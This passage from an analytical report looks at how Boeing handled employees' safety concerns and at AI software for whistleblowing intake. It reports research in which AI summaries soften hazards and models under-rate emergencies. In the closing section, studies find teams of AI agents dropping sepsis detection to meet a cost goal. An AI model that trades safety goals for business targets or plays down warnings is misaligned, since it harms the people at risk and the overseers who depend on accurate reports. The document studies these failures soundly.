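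These weaknesses made one another worse. Employees who distrusted Speak Up could go to a manager instead, but the manager might not write anything down. If they distrusted their manager and used Speak Up, the report might come back to that same manager for investigation. Boeing's slogan for the behavior it wanted was "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the experts saw little or no attention to seeking or listening.

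### Why this is harder to detect than an ignored hotline

An auditor at Wells Fargo could have sampled complaints and traced them to the sales goals. The same method would have missed many concerns at Boeing, because conversations with managers often leave no record.

Suppose ten mechanics in different buildings each tell their supervisor that they can't finish a wiring job properly in the time allowed. Each supervisor may sensibly give that mechanic another hour. But unless the supervisors record these conversations, the company's statistics will show no reports about wiring, nobody will learn that ten people have the same problem, and the schedule will stay the same for everyone else.

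The panel accepted that telling a manager may work well, and recommended that Boeing require managers to document, track and resolve safety concerns. That would help when a manager is willing but busy. It wouldn't help much when the manager is the source of the pressure, since the same manager would decide what to write down. Employees in that position still need a channel that bypasses their manager, and Boeing had to make Speak Up more trustworthy for it to serve that purpose.

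Having separate systems also makes it harder to assign responsibility. In Washington State, Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA had agreed on a joint reporting program, but some other Boeing sites had none. The panel could not tell Boeing's older methods of tracking safety apart from its newer ones.

### What a rise in reports can show

On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, according to NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (*Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the In-Flight Separation of Left Mid*). OPB (2025) reports that during a repair, workers had removed the bolts holding the plug and never put them back.

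Boeing then urged its employees to use Speak Up. In the first two months of 2024, they submitted more than six times as many reports as in the same months of 2023. Boeing calls the increase "a sign of progress toward a robust reporting culture" in its *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024). AirInsight asked in *The Daily Boeing* (2024) whether the increase might simply be a rash of concerns after the accident.

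The number of submissions depends on three things:

submissions = concerns that employees have × share they report to anyone × share of those reports that go through Speak Up

The total number of Speak Up submissions can rise because there are more hazards, because growing trust leads employees to report more of them, or because employees take more of their reports to Speak Up instead of to managers. If the share of reports going to Speak Up rose from 10% to 60%, submissions would increase sixfold without any additional employee speaking up. That shift would still be useful, because it would create records of concerns that employees had previously raised only in conversation. But the total alone isn't enough to tell which of the three causes is behind an increase.

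Later figures give some idea of how long the surge lasted. According to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), submissions rose by 220% from 2023 to 2024, which means 3.2 times as many. An update to the report adds that reporting nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. If the 2023 reports arrived evenly through the year, these percentages imply roughly the following monthly levels:

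| Period | Submissions per month (2023 = 1) | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2024 | More than 6 | A rise of more than 500% |
| March–December 2024 | At most 2.6 | (12 × 3.2 − 2 × 6) ÷ 10 |
| 2025 | Almost 4 | "Nearly quadrupled" |

Submissions fell by more than half after February 2024, which suggests that the accident and the publicity campaign caused much of the initial surge. The growth in 2025 is harder to explain that way, so it is somewhat better evidence of a lasting change in how employees report. These figures don't show what Boeing did with the reports. Wells Fargo kept its sales goals in place through eight years of rising hotline complaints.

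### Whether reports now get resolved

Boeing says it no longer assigns a Speak Up report to the submitter's direct manager. It has trained the staff who handle reports, and employees can follow the status of their own reports on a private dashboard. A committee with members from Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA reviews certain safety reports from union members in Washington State. The committee may be the most valuable change, because it lets people outside Boeing's management see the reports.

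Boeing's rule excludes only the direct manager from handling a report, and says that a "third party" then evaluates and resolves the issue. Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture* takes this to mean someone with no connection to the employee or the manager, but the wording would also allow the manager's boss or a colleague. Mohawk's complaint was about a group of managers, so a safer rule would exclude everyone accused in the report and their subordinates.

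The dashboard should help with the old complaint that people who filed reports never heard back. Boeing says its employees can also see data on the outcomes of reports. Its public account of Speak Up gives the growth in submissions, but not how many reports investigators confirmed, how long investigations took, or how many reports led to a repair or a new procedure, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Boeing resolves more of the reports it receives.

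Boeing publishes results from a survey of employees who inspect and approve work on the FAA's behalf. The share who said someone had interfered with them in the past year fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. Boeing sent the 2024 survey to just over 900 people and 67% answered, so 8.9% is about 54 people. For 2025, Boeing reports a statistically significant improvement since 2022. An outside company ran the 2024 survey under FAA oversight, which makes the trend more credible, but the survey measures pressure on employees and not what happens to their reports.

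The FAA found that a Boeing employee had pressured a co-worker, who was acting on the agency's behalf, to approve a 737 MAX that the co-worker had determined did not meet the standards. In January 2026, Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for this and other violations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). The findings date from the months around the door-plug accident, so the fine is poor evidence of how well the later reforms work.

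In June 2025, the NTSB blamed the company in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, although Homendy credited Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with many safety improvements. The agency's board members said that employees throughout the company needed to understand its safety plan as well as executives did, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. According to CBS News, the NTSB also recommended that an independent panel review Boeing's safety culture, so it evidently did not think that the 2024 review and Boeing's response had settled the matter.

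Allegations of retaliation have continued in at least one part of the group. Popa (2026), in *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit over rushed software*, describes a lawsuit alleging that the subsidiary, Wisk Aero, cut FAA-required software testing to meet a deadline and then fired the manager who reported this internally. No court has yet confirmed the claim, and a case at a subsidiary is weak evidence about the 737 factory.

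Boeing's current safety chief, Don Ruhmann, seems to share some of the expert panel's doubts about relying on formal systems. According to the German article *Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen*, he told a conference in November 2026 that anyone who depends only on dashboards and reports risks losing touch, and that difficult information usually comes out first on the factory floor. He is probably right about where problems surface, so it is important to know whether supervisors now record what employees tell them, which Boeing's published Speak Up figures don't show.

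A new government audit may not answer it either. The Transportation Department's inspector general is examining how the FAA oversees aircraft makers and their suppliers, while the agency is returning more self-certification authority to Boeing (Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*). The announcement describes an audit of how the FAA assesses risk and checks suppliers' quality, not of what Boeing does with its employees' reports (*US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*).

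## Deciding which intake tasks to give to software

At Wells Fargo and Boeing, people decided which reports went no further. Software can now do much of that work, from answering the phone to setting a report's priority. Vendors often sell these functions as features that customers can switch on or off individually, so whoever builds a channel has to decide on each task separately.

### What vendors sell

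Suppose the technician who knows about the switched-off interlock calls a hotline with no human operator. On the hotline that FaceUp's *AI-powered Hotline Overview* describes, a voice agent answers, tells her that it is an AI system and is recording, and lets her explain in her own words. It then asks what happened, when, where and who was involved. A typical call takes two to four minutes, according to FaceUp's *Reporting via AI-powered Hotline (Caller Experience)*. Afterwards she gets a text message with a key she can use to return to her case.

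Other vendors sell similar products. Whispli advertises a voice agent that creates a case "without a single human operator involved". In September, NAVEX (2026) launched Nira for Intake, a guided conversation from which reporters can transfer to a person in the company's contact center.

Software then turns the conversation into a case file. FaceUp's product transcribes the call and keeps the recording. The software described in SpeakUp's *AI intelligence layer* translates reports from more than 100 languages and preserves the original text. The German vendor EQS says in *AI across your compliance program* that its software also removes personal data, summarizes the report, assigns a category and scores the severity, all before anyone opens the case.

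Some products also determine who gets the report. EQS's *AI-powered whistleblowing and case management software* describes automatic assignment based on six attributes that the customer configures. AllVoices' *Whistleblower hotline, case management, and reporting in one platform* says the software will classify, route and score every report under the customer's rules, with "no manual triage".

Two further tasks come later in a case. In July 2026, NAVEX released a feature that suggests related cases and gives reasons for each match. AllVoices' *Whistleblower Hotline* describes an assistant that drafts acknowledgments and other messages to the reporter for a person to review.

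It is hard to tell how many organizations use these features. NAVEX has 13,000 customers, EQS more than 14,000 and SpeakUp more than 750, but these totals include customers who buy other products or leave the AI switched off. EQS reserves automatic classification and summaries for its plan for organizations with over 5,000 employees, and FaceUp charges extra for its AI hotline.

### Software that advises and software that decides

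Intake software can advise a person by showing them the original report with added information, or it can make decisions that change who sees the report, when they see it, or what it contains when it reaches them.

Suppose software mislabels the technician's report as a civility complaint. A compliance officer who reads her message alongside the label can correct the mistake. But if the software uses the label to send the report to human resources, the compliance officer may never open it.

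NAVEX's tools for investigators mostly make suggestions. Investigators can accept, edit, regenerate or decline the software's output, according to NAVEX's *How AI Streamlines Whistleblowing Intake and Investigations*. AllVoices is harder to classify because it advertises triage without manual work but also promises human review of every output. Both statements could be true if someone reviews each report after the software has scored and routed it, but the routing would already have determined who reviews it.

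EQS lets customers decide where a person must approve the software's work. The same product can therefore be set up to make recommendations for a person to approve at one company and to act without approval at another, so a buyer has to check the settings as well as the brochure.

Whispli's voice agent chooses the questions and extracts the "key information", so it partly determines what the case contains, even though Whispli says that none of its AI features triggers an automatic action on a case. EQS's assistant has a similar effect later on, because it answers investigators' questions using AI-written summaries of the files instead of their full contents. A detail missing from a summary will probably be missing from the answers too.

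A builder can test any feature by assuming its output is wrong and checking whether a person with authority would still see the original report just as soon. If so, the feature is only advisory. A priority score may pass this test at a company that gets one report a day but fail at one with a backlog of 500, where a low score can delay a report by weeks.

### The case for automation

One of the best arguments for software is that it can ask questions while the reporter is still there. Many anonymous reporters never return to the system, so the first contact may be the only chance to ask for a missing detail. A language model can adapt its questions to the reporter's answers, unlike an ordinary web form.

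In October 2025, EQS and an association of German compliance officers published a test of six language models on 120 compliance tasks. Radical Compliance's *Study Ranks AI Models on Compliance Tasks* reports that, on the tasks about conflicts of interest, such as an employee whose relative works for a supplier, the models were perfect at categorizing the employee's disclosure but much worse at identifying what further information to collect.

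The models have since improved. In a second edition, EQS (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every step of a simulated conflict-of-interest process, from classification to choosing a remedy. EQS tested the steps separately, but errors can add up when the steps are connected. If each of the four steps had a 90% chance of success and errors were independent, all four would succeed about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). EQS also sells this kind of software. Conflict-of-interest disclosures are probably tidier than a frightened employee's account of a hazard, too.

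Software can cover more languages than human staff. FaceUp's voice agent speaks 57, and callers can switch between them during the call (FaceUp's *AI-powered or automated hotlines*). Ethicontrol, a vendor that uses only native speakers, lists 11 and offers others on request. Without machine translation, callers at a company with workers in dozens of countries may wait a long time for an interpreter.

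The argument for having software take calls at night is weaker. Ethicontrol's *Specialised contact center* says that 99% of calls to companies operating in one country arrive during working hours. If the invented company received a quarter of its 300 reports by phone, it would get fewer than one call a year outside those hours. A factory with night shifts may get more, but Ethicontrol's solution for calls outside working hours is an answering machine and a person who transcribes the message, because AI "still sometimes messes up".

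Vendors also argue that software is more consistent. SpeakUp's *AI voice reporting vs call center* says that call-center staff may miss critical questions or fail to recognize a policy violation. This is plausible, but operators vary, and some services, such as Deloitte's *Conduct Watch*, train specialists for this work. Software can be inconsistent too. FaceUp's *Known Limitations & Important Considerations (AI Hotline)* warns that calls can differ from one another, and that they end automatically after ten minutes.

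Finding patterns across reports is probably the safest intake task to give to software, because a wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes of an investigator's time and leaves every report where it was. Occupational Health & Safety's *AI in the Public Sector* gives the example of several minor complaints about broken equipment that together reveal a serious hazard. Wells Fargo's oversight team assessed one banker at a time, so software that compared cases across branches might have prompted someone to look at the sales goals. But software can only compare recorded concerns, so it would not have helped with the Boeing warnings that managers never wrote down.

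### Whether people tell software more

Some reporters may find it easier to talk to a machine because it can't look shocked or gossip. Most experiments on this have involved medicine, surveys or job interviews.

One experiment on whistleblowing suggests that whether people prefer a live or virtual agent depends on the medium. In *Technology Advancements for Whistleblowing Reporting Platforms*, Gao asked people how likely they would be to report. On the phone, they were more willing to report to a live agent because they felt more supported. Online, they preferred a virtual agent, which they thought was more efficient and gave them more control. They did not consider online reporting significantly more anonymous than the phone. These were stated intentions, and people who witness real misconduct may behave differently.

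A medical experiment found no advantage for software. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Everyone was given the same script, but some imagined a doctor in person, some a doctor online and some a chatbot.

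| Imagined listener | Participants | Mean willingness to disclose | Agreement that they had chatted with a machine (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor in person | 98 | 4.78 | 3.10 |
| Doctor online | 141 | 4.23 | 5.12 |
| Chatbot | 134 | 3.85 | 5.92 |

People were significantly less willing to confide in the chatbot than in a doctor in person. The difference between the chatbot and the online doctor could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). This second comparison is the relevant one for a web channel, but it is weak because many participants apparently thought the online doctor was also a machine. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that people will disclose more to a chatbot than to a person typing.

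The largest experiment comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a firm randomly assigned its job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The firm randomized 67,056 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. Human recruiters made all hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, which suggests that software can collect information that people find useful.

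About 80% of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI. Chicago Booth lists convenience, a more standardized process and perceived fairness as possible reasons. These reasons may matter less to a whistleblower, who has more to fear from speaking than a job applicant.

In the same experiment, however, technical glitches disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes from them, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Software that conducts the conversation may therefore increase the time a person needs to review the notes.

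Smaller studies help explain why people react differently. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be judging them, but others gave shallower answers without a human listener. When the bot asked several questions at once, participants sometimes answered only the first. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing topics such as crime and personal finances with an AI as with a person, but that result comes from follow-up surveys, which may have missed people who disliked the AI.

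People can also tell software too much. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested chatbot interviews on a sensitive topic with 188 people and found that they overshared. Some could edit their transcripts afterwards, alone or with AI help. Editing with AI help reduced the personal details they disclosed without lowering the quality of the data. A speak-up channel could offer the same help before an anonymous reporter submits, with the reporter deciding what to remove.

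Vendor surveys find more enthusiasm. Case IQ, which sells case-management software, reports that nearly 70% of US employees have no concerns about AI whistleblowing tools, and that respondents would rather report to a chatbot or voicebot than to human resources. Many reporters worry that human resources will side with management, so a comparison with a trained operator outside the company would be more useful.

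Because preferences vary so much, a channel should let reporters choose between software and a person. Gao's results suggest that offering a person matters most for phone reports.

### What it costs to read every report

If a person receives each report directly and spends 20 minutes reading or hearing it, including going through attachments and noting the decision, the invented company's 300 reports would take 100 hours a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $10,000. Twenty minutes seems more than enough for a typical FaceUp call, which lasts two to four minutes, but a report with 30 pages of maintenance logs will take longer.

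The next table uses the invented company's rate of 1.5 reports per 100 employees. It assumes a senior manager can spare five hours a week for 48 weeks a year, and a full-time reader works 1,600 hours a year.

| Reports a year | Hours of reading | Employees | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 20,000 | One senior manager for about two hours a week |
| 720 | 240 | 48,000 | One senior manager for five hours a week |
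| 4,800 | 1,600 | 320,000 | One full-time reader |
| 7,350 | 2,450 | 490,000 | About one and a half full-time readers |

One busy senior manager can therefore practically read every report only up to around 700 a year. Beyond that, the organization can divide the reports among several named people, provided each has the authority to act. The last row matches the size of Teleperformance, an outsourcing company that uses EQS's system for nearly 490,000 employees. Even at 3.1 reports per 100 employees, the overall rate in NAVEX's data, a company that size would need only about three full-time readers. Wells Fargo's oversight team received 10,964 allegations in 2014, which would have required a little over two full-time readers.

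Volume becomes an obstacle when a channel also takes complaints from customers or the public. At 100,000 messages a year, the organization would need about 21 full-time readers, and some automatic sorting would be hard to avoid. A separate line for employees would keep their reports out of that queue.

Language models could change these figures by making complaints easier to write. If employees sent twice as many reports and each took twice as long to read, the invented company would need 400 hours a year instead of 100. That is about eight hours a week, which is too much for the senior manager but no more than a quarter of a full-time job. The company can watch for this by tracking the number of reports, their average length and the minutes spent on each.

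Automation may not reduce the total work. Forrester's *Total Economic Impact*, an assessment of EQS's software, models a composite customer that pays $243,000 over three years for a package that includes whistleblowing software. It adds $129,000 for handling cases, on the assumption that the software will bring in 30% more of them. The additional reports may well be a benefit, but people still have to investigate them.

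### Dividing the tasks

At 300 reports a year, cost is not a good reason to let software decide who sees a report. Software can still do a lot before anyone reads a report, as long as the original stays unchanged and reaches the named reader without delay.

A company can also reasonably let software raise a report's priority but not lower it. If software wrongly marked 30 of the 300 reports as urgent and each false alarm took an extra 20 minutes, the company would lose ten hours a year, whereas one wrong downgrade could hide one of the three serious warnings. FaceUp's hotline can alert an emergency contact when a caller describes immediate danger, but FaceUp warns customers that detection isn't guaranteed, because vague descriptions may not trigger an alert.

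Readers should see the original report before a summary of it, since someone who starts with the summary will probably look for what it mentions. Having people check the software's work afterwards doesn't fully solve this. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes experiments with résumé-handling software in which human checkpoints reduced unsupported claims but did not remove every subtle error.

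| Task | Software may do this unaided | Only after a person has read or heard the original | Software should not do this | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the call | Say that it is software and record the caller's account | Tell a returning caller the status that the reader has entered | Refuse or delay a transfer to a person | Some callers will speak only to a person |
| Asking follow-up questions | Ask neutral questions, one at a time | Send further questions that the reader has approved | Reject a report because answers are missing | Many anonymous reporters never return, but pressure may make them hang up |
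| Transcription | Produce a searchable text | Supply the working text for the investigation | Replace the recording | A missing "not" reverses the meaning, and only the recording reveals it |
| Translation | Put a draft next to the original | Supply evidence, once a speaker of the language has checked it | Replace the original | A reader who doesn't know the language can't spot the errors |
| Removing identifying details | Suggest cuts to the reporter before submission | Redact copies for other staff | Cut details from the only copy | The detail that identifies the reporter may also locate the hazard |
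| Summarizing | Prepare a summary but not show it yet | Show the summary to the reader and investigators | Stand in for the original during triage | Nobody can see what a summary omits by reading the summary |
| Suggesting a category and priority | Mark a report as urgent | Suggest a category for the record | Lower a report's priority or close it | A false alarm costs minutes, while a wrong downgrade can cause a missed report |
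| Routing | Deliver every report to the named reader and alert an emergency contact | Pass the case to the investigator whom the reader has chosen | Choose the only recipient | The recipient may lack authority or be the person accused |
| Finding similar cases | List possible matches with reasons | Link the cases that the reader confirms | Merge or close reports as duplicates | A link adds information, while a merger can hide a new danger |
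| Drafting replies | Send a standard acknowledgment | Draft a personal reply for the reader to correct and send | Promise action or tell the reporter that a concern is unfounded | Only a person with authority can keep the promise or answer for the judgment |

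## How automated intake can stop a serious report

Once software can close, rewrite, rank or route reports before anyone with authority has read them, a single error can be enough to lose a warning. Suppose the technician types this into her company's web form:

"My foreman shouted at me last night for switching the line 4 guard interlock back on. The crew turns it off so we can meet the target. Nobody has been hurt yet. I'm the only technician on nights."

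A person who knows the factory would probably see the danger at once. Intake software could mishandle almost every part of the message.

### How the technician's message could get lost

Software could close a serious report as a duplicate. Suppose someone reported a faulty interlock on line 4 in spring and maintenance replaced it. Later, someone reports that people are switching off the new one. A program that compares texts may match the two reports because they mention the same part on the same line, although they describe different problems. Even a true repeat would be worth reading, because it would suggest that the first fix had failed.

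The New Orleans 911 center screens for duplicates more carefully. One car crash can bring in many calls, so OPCD, the agency that runs the center, lets software answer some of them. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI*, the software answers only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 meters of a crash that someone has already reported. It asks whether the call is about that crash. Callers who give any answer other than "yes" go back to the queue for a human operator, as OPCD's *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026) explains. Callers who say yes are told to stay on the line if they were involved or know more, and the center still logs and records the call. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) confirms that the center has kept the software to this limited role.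 The caller decides whether the call is a duplicate, but the technician would have no such say if software compared her message with old cases after she had sent it.

The technician's message also begins with a quarrel, so software may take it for a personal grievance and close it as off-topic. Language models seem to give too much weight to how an account begins. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in a conversation between a nurse and an emergency patient, and found that information beyond the opening complaint did not improve the models' judgment of urgency. The software might handle her report better if she put the interlock first, but frightened people don't always start with what matters most.

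Even if the software keeps the case open, it may give it a low priority. "Nobody has been hurt yet" is true, so a severity scale based on injuries would put the case near the bottom. A good interviewer would ask how often people reach into the machine. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) raises the concern that models given only a sparse medical history may list a dangerous diagnosis as a possibility without asking about the warning sign that would point to it.

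A summary can make a report seem less serious without containing a false statement. "Employee reports disagreement with supervisor over equipment settings" is accurate, but nobody would stop a machine because of it. The British consumer organization Which? found a similar problem when it compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries of hotels with the reviews underneath (*Tripadvisor AI tool gives glowing reviews to dangerous hotels*). Guests at a Turkish hotel had reported repeated sexual harassment by staff, and two said that an employee had followed their daughters. The summary described the service as "friendly" and mentioned "lapses" that a few guests had noted. The summary for a hotel in Cape Verde described its cleanliness as "spotless", although the reviews contained 102 mentions of food poisoning.

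Tripadvisor rejected the criticism, saying that its systems suppress summaries for hotels with warnings about serious incidents such as deaths or sexual assault, and that users can easily read the original reviews. Its summaries present the most common themes, which is reasonable for describing a hotel but bad for finding hazards. If 3 of 300 reports concern a dangerous machine, a summary of common themes will leave them out. Google's summary of the Cape Verde hotel did warn of illness, so software can avoid this kind of softening.

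Summaries of a single record can also be wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a patient whose systolic blood pressure reached 177, above the alert threshold of 140. The model's summary stated that it had stayed within normal limits. *DeepFaith* (2026) cites Kramer and colleagues, who found that fully automatic summaries of security incidents often left out key details and that results were more reliable when people took part.

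These errors can also make things sound worse. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how often older models changed a text's framing when summarizing it, for example from negative to neutral. Most of the models did so in 14.5% to 16% of texts, and one small model did so in 34.5%. In news interviews the changes went in both directions, and in product reviews the models mostly toned down praise. Even if errors in both directions cancel out over thousands of texts, a company with three serious reports a year can't rely on that.

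Software can also split the message, sending the part about the shouting to human resources and the part about the interlock to maintenance. Human resources would ask the foreman to apologize, maintenance would test the interlock and find that it works, and both would close their cases. Neither would learn that the foreman had shouted at her for making the machine safe, or ask about the production target.

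A pattern can disappear in the same way if technicians on several lines describe the practice in different words. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured how much wording matters when AI systems decide complaints about financial companies. Language models rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles each, imitating people of different ages, places, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Changes to the relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as style, so the decisions depended mostly on those facts. Still, if one of three matching reports ends up in another category, an investigator may not notice the other two.

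A routing rule may send the technician's message to someone accused in it. If the software assigns equipment reports to whoever runs the line, the recipient could be the foreman or the manager who set the target. Boeing's procedures allowed much the same thing without AI. A rule that stops people from receiving reports that name them would not help here, because the technician wrote "my foreman" and gave no name.

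A low-ranked report may also wait indefinitely. If a compliance officer has time to open 120 reports a year and always takes the highest-ranked ones, new arrivals will keep overtaking the technician's message. A technician on the night shift is unlikely to know anyone at headquarters, but people with connections can sometimes get around such a queue. The digital-rights organization SMEX describes a journalist who was targeted with abuse on one of Meta's platforms and had to use her contacts at the company to get the content reviewed.

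She might also give up halfway. A voice agent that asks for dates, names and documents, and then whether she has spoken to her supervisor, may make her feel that she has too little to report. A chatbot's answers could even discourage her from reporting. When Which? asked Tripadvisor's chat assistant about the risk of food poisoning at the Cape Verde hotel, the assistant replied that food poisoning was "quite unlikely". *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a medical study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but much less accurate advice when real people supplied the facts. Some people left out information or misread the model's first answer.

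Finally, the message identifies its author even without her name, because she is the only technician on the night shift. If the software copies that sentence into an automatic notice to the line's managers, they will know who reported them. She may then stop answering questions, and her colleagues may decide to keep quiet.

The text may also go to an outside AI company. In May 2026, EthicsPortal's *Whistleblower reports do not belong inside an LLM* listed seven hotline platforms that pass reports through language models and reported that only one of the platforms named its AI suppliers. EthicsPortal sells a rival product without AI, so it has an interest in the comparison. A buyer can check the claim by asking each vendor which companies process its reports.

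These failures leave different traces:

| What happened to the report | What the record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Closed as a duplicate | The status "duplicate" and a link to the older case | Any sign that a person compared the two |
| Closed as off-topic | The status "out of scope", perhaps with an automatic referral | A matching case in the other department |
| Given a low priority | A severity score | A reason that mentions the interlock |
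| Softened in summary | The summary, and the original if the system keeps it | Any sign that someone opened the original |
| Split | Two cases, each with an owner and an outcome | A link between them |
| Sent to the person accused | The recipient's name and the time of assignment | A note that the report concerns the recipient |
| Delayed | A long gap between arrival and first opening | An alert about the gap |
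| Abandoned | At most a call log or an unfinished form | A case number |
| Exposed | Lists of who opened the file and who got notices | Any record of who guessed her identity |

A reviewer who checked only case statuses would see nothing wrong with most of these cases. Abandoned reports are the hardest to find because they leave no case to examine, but planted test reports can show where the intake conversation fails.

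### How well language models judge urgency

The closest experiment to a speak-up channel concerns hospital incident reporting. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 5,074 reports of patient incidents. The models had to decide whether Minnesota's rules required the hospital to report the incident, and they could first query a simulated records system. A language model wrote the reports, basing their style and setting on real Japanese ones. Two patient-safety experts reviewed 90 of them and agreed with the intended answer in 87.

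Some reports contained every necessary fact, while others left out a decisive one, requiring a follow-up question from the model. In the rest, the facts were complete but the rules were unclear, so the right response was to pass the case to a person.

| Model | Correct, complete reports | Correct, missing fact | Correct, unclear rules | Asked nothing when a fact was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
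| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 92.4% | 65.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 91.9% | 66.5% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.8% | 89.9% | 56.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.8% | 67.9% | 6.2% | 77.1% |

GPT-5 was right about 90% of all reports but passed on only 7.8% of the unclear ones. It called another 72% of them reportable and presumably dismissed the remaining 20% or so. For GPT-5.5, the remainder was about 1%. Han and colleagues regard over-reporting as a problem because false alarms overwhelm safety staff, but for a company that gets one report a day, it is a better error than wrongly dismissing a report. Real reports are also messier than these, so the results for complete reports may be optimistic.

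Medical triage provides more evidence on how AI systems judge urgency. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for medical questions, rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. When the account described friends or family playing down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly toward less urgent care. The technician's remark that nobody has been hurt yet might have a similar effect on an intake system.

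The test's format may explain part of the 52%. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models' multiple-choice and free-text answers on 60 cases. Free text raised one model's accuracy by 17 percentage points but lowered another's by 10. The researchers could tell from the models' internal activity which cases were emergencies while the models processed the description, but that information was weaker when the models chose a multiple-choice answer. Intake software often has to fill in a priority field with a few fixed options. A company should test the software with that field in place, because a model that discusses a hazard sensibly may still pick the wrong option.

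The way researchers score a test can hide errors too. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), which covers primary care in Nigeria, the small model Llama 3.1 8B referred all 100 emergencies to a hospital but marked 77 of them "today" instead of "now". A yes-or-no measure of referrals missed those 77 errors, so the model looked completely safe. A similar error in the technician's case would be a rating of "high" when she needed "urgent".

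Newer models and better set-ups make fewer of these mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. *ALLMTS* (2026) combined GPT-5.2 with explicit triage rules and underrated only 2% of 50 scenarios. Two earlier methods underrated 10% and 18% with the same model, so the set-up can matter as much as the model. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), none of the four leading language-model set-ups underrated a case by two or more levels, while older kinds of text classifier did so in 27% to 31% of cases.

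People misjudge urgency as well. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of harm in 10 incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several models matched the experts' eventual consensus at least that well, although ten incidents are too few for a firm conclusion. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) simulated a busy clinic, in which a model missed one of the critical patients (7.7%). The paper compares this with published disagreement of 10% to 15% in manual triage, but two nurses can disagree without either missing a critical patient.

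A company could have its intake software refer a report to a person whenever the software is unsure. That works only if the software's stated confidence drops when it makes a serious error. In *ELICITED* (2026), stated confidence did drop for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but it rose for some other models.

### When several AI agents share the work

If separate AI agents transcribe, summarize, score and route a report, each can complete its own task while none checks whether the warning reaches a person. Research on other kinds of work suggests this danger is real. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents were better than single agents at meeting business goals but worse at respecting ethical and safety goals.

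In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the reason. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favor. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers ran each version about 30 times per model.

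The teams' programs usually caught fewer sepsis cases. The share fell by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only by about 5 and 1 with two less capable models. When agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent or by testing the team on a different task.

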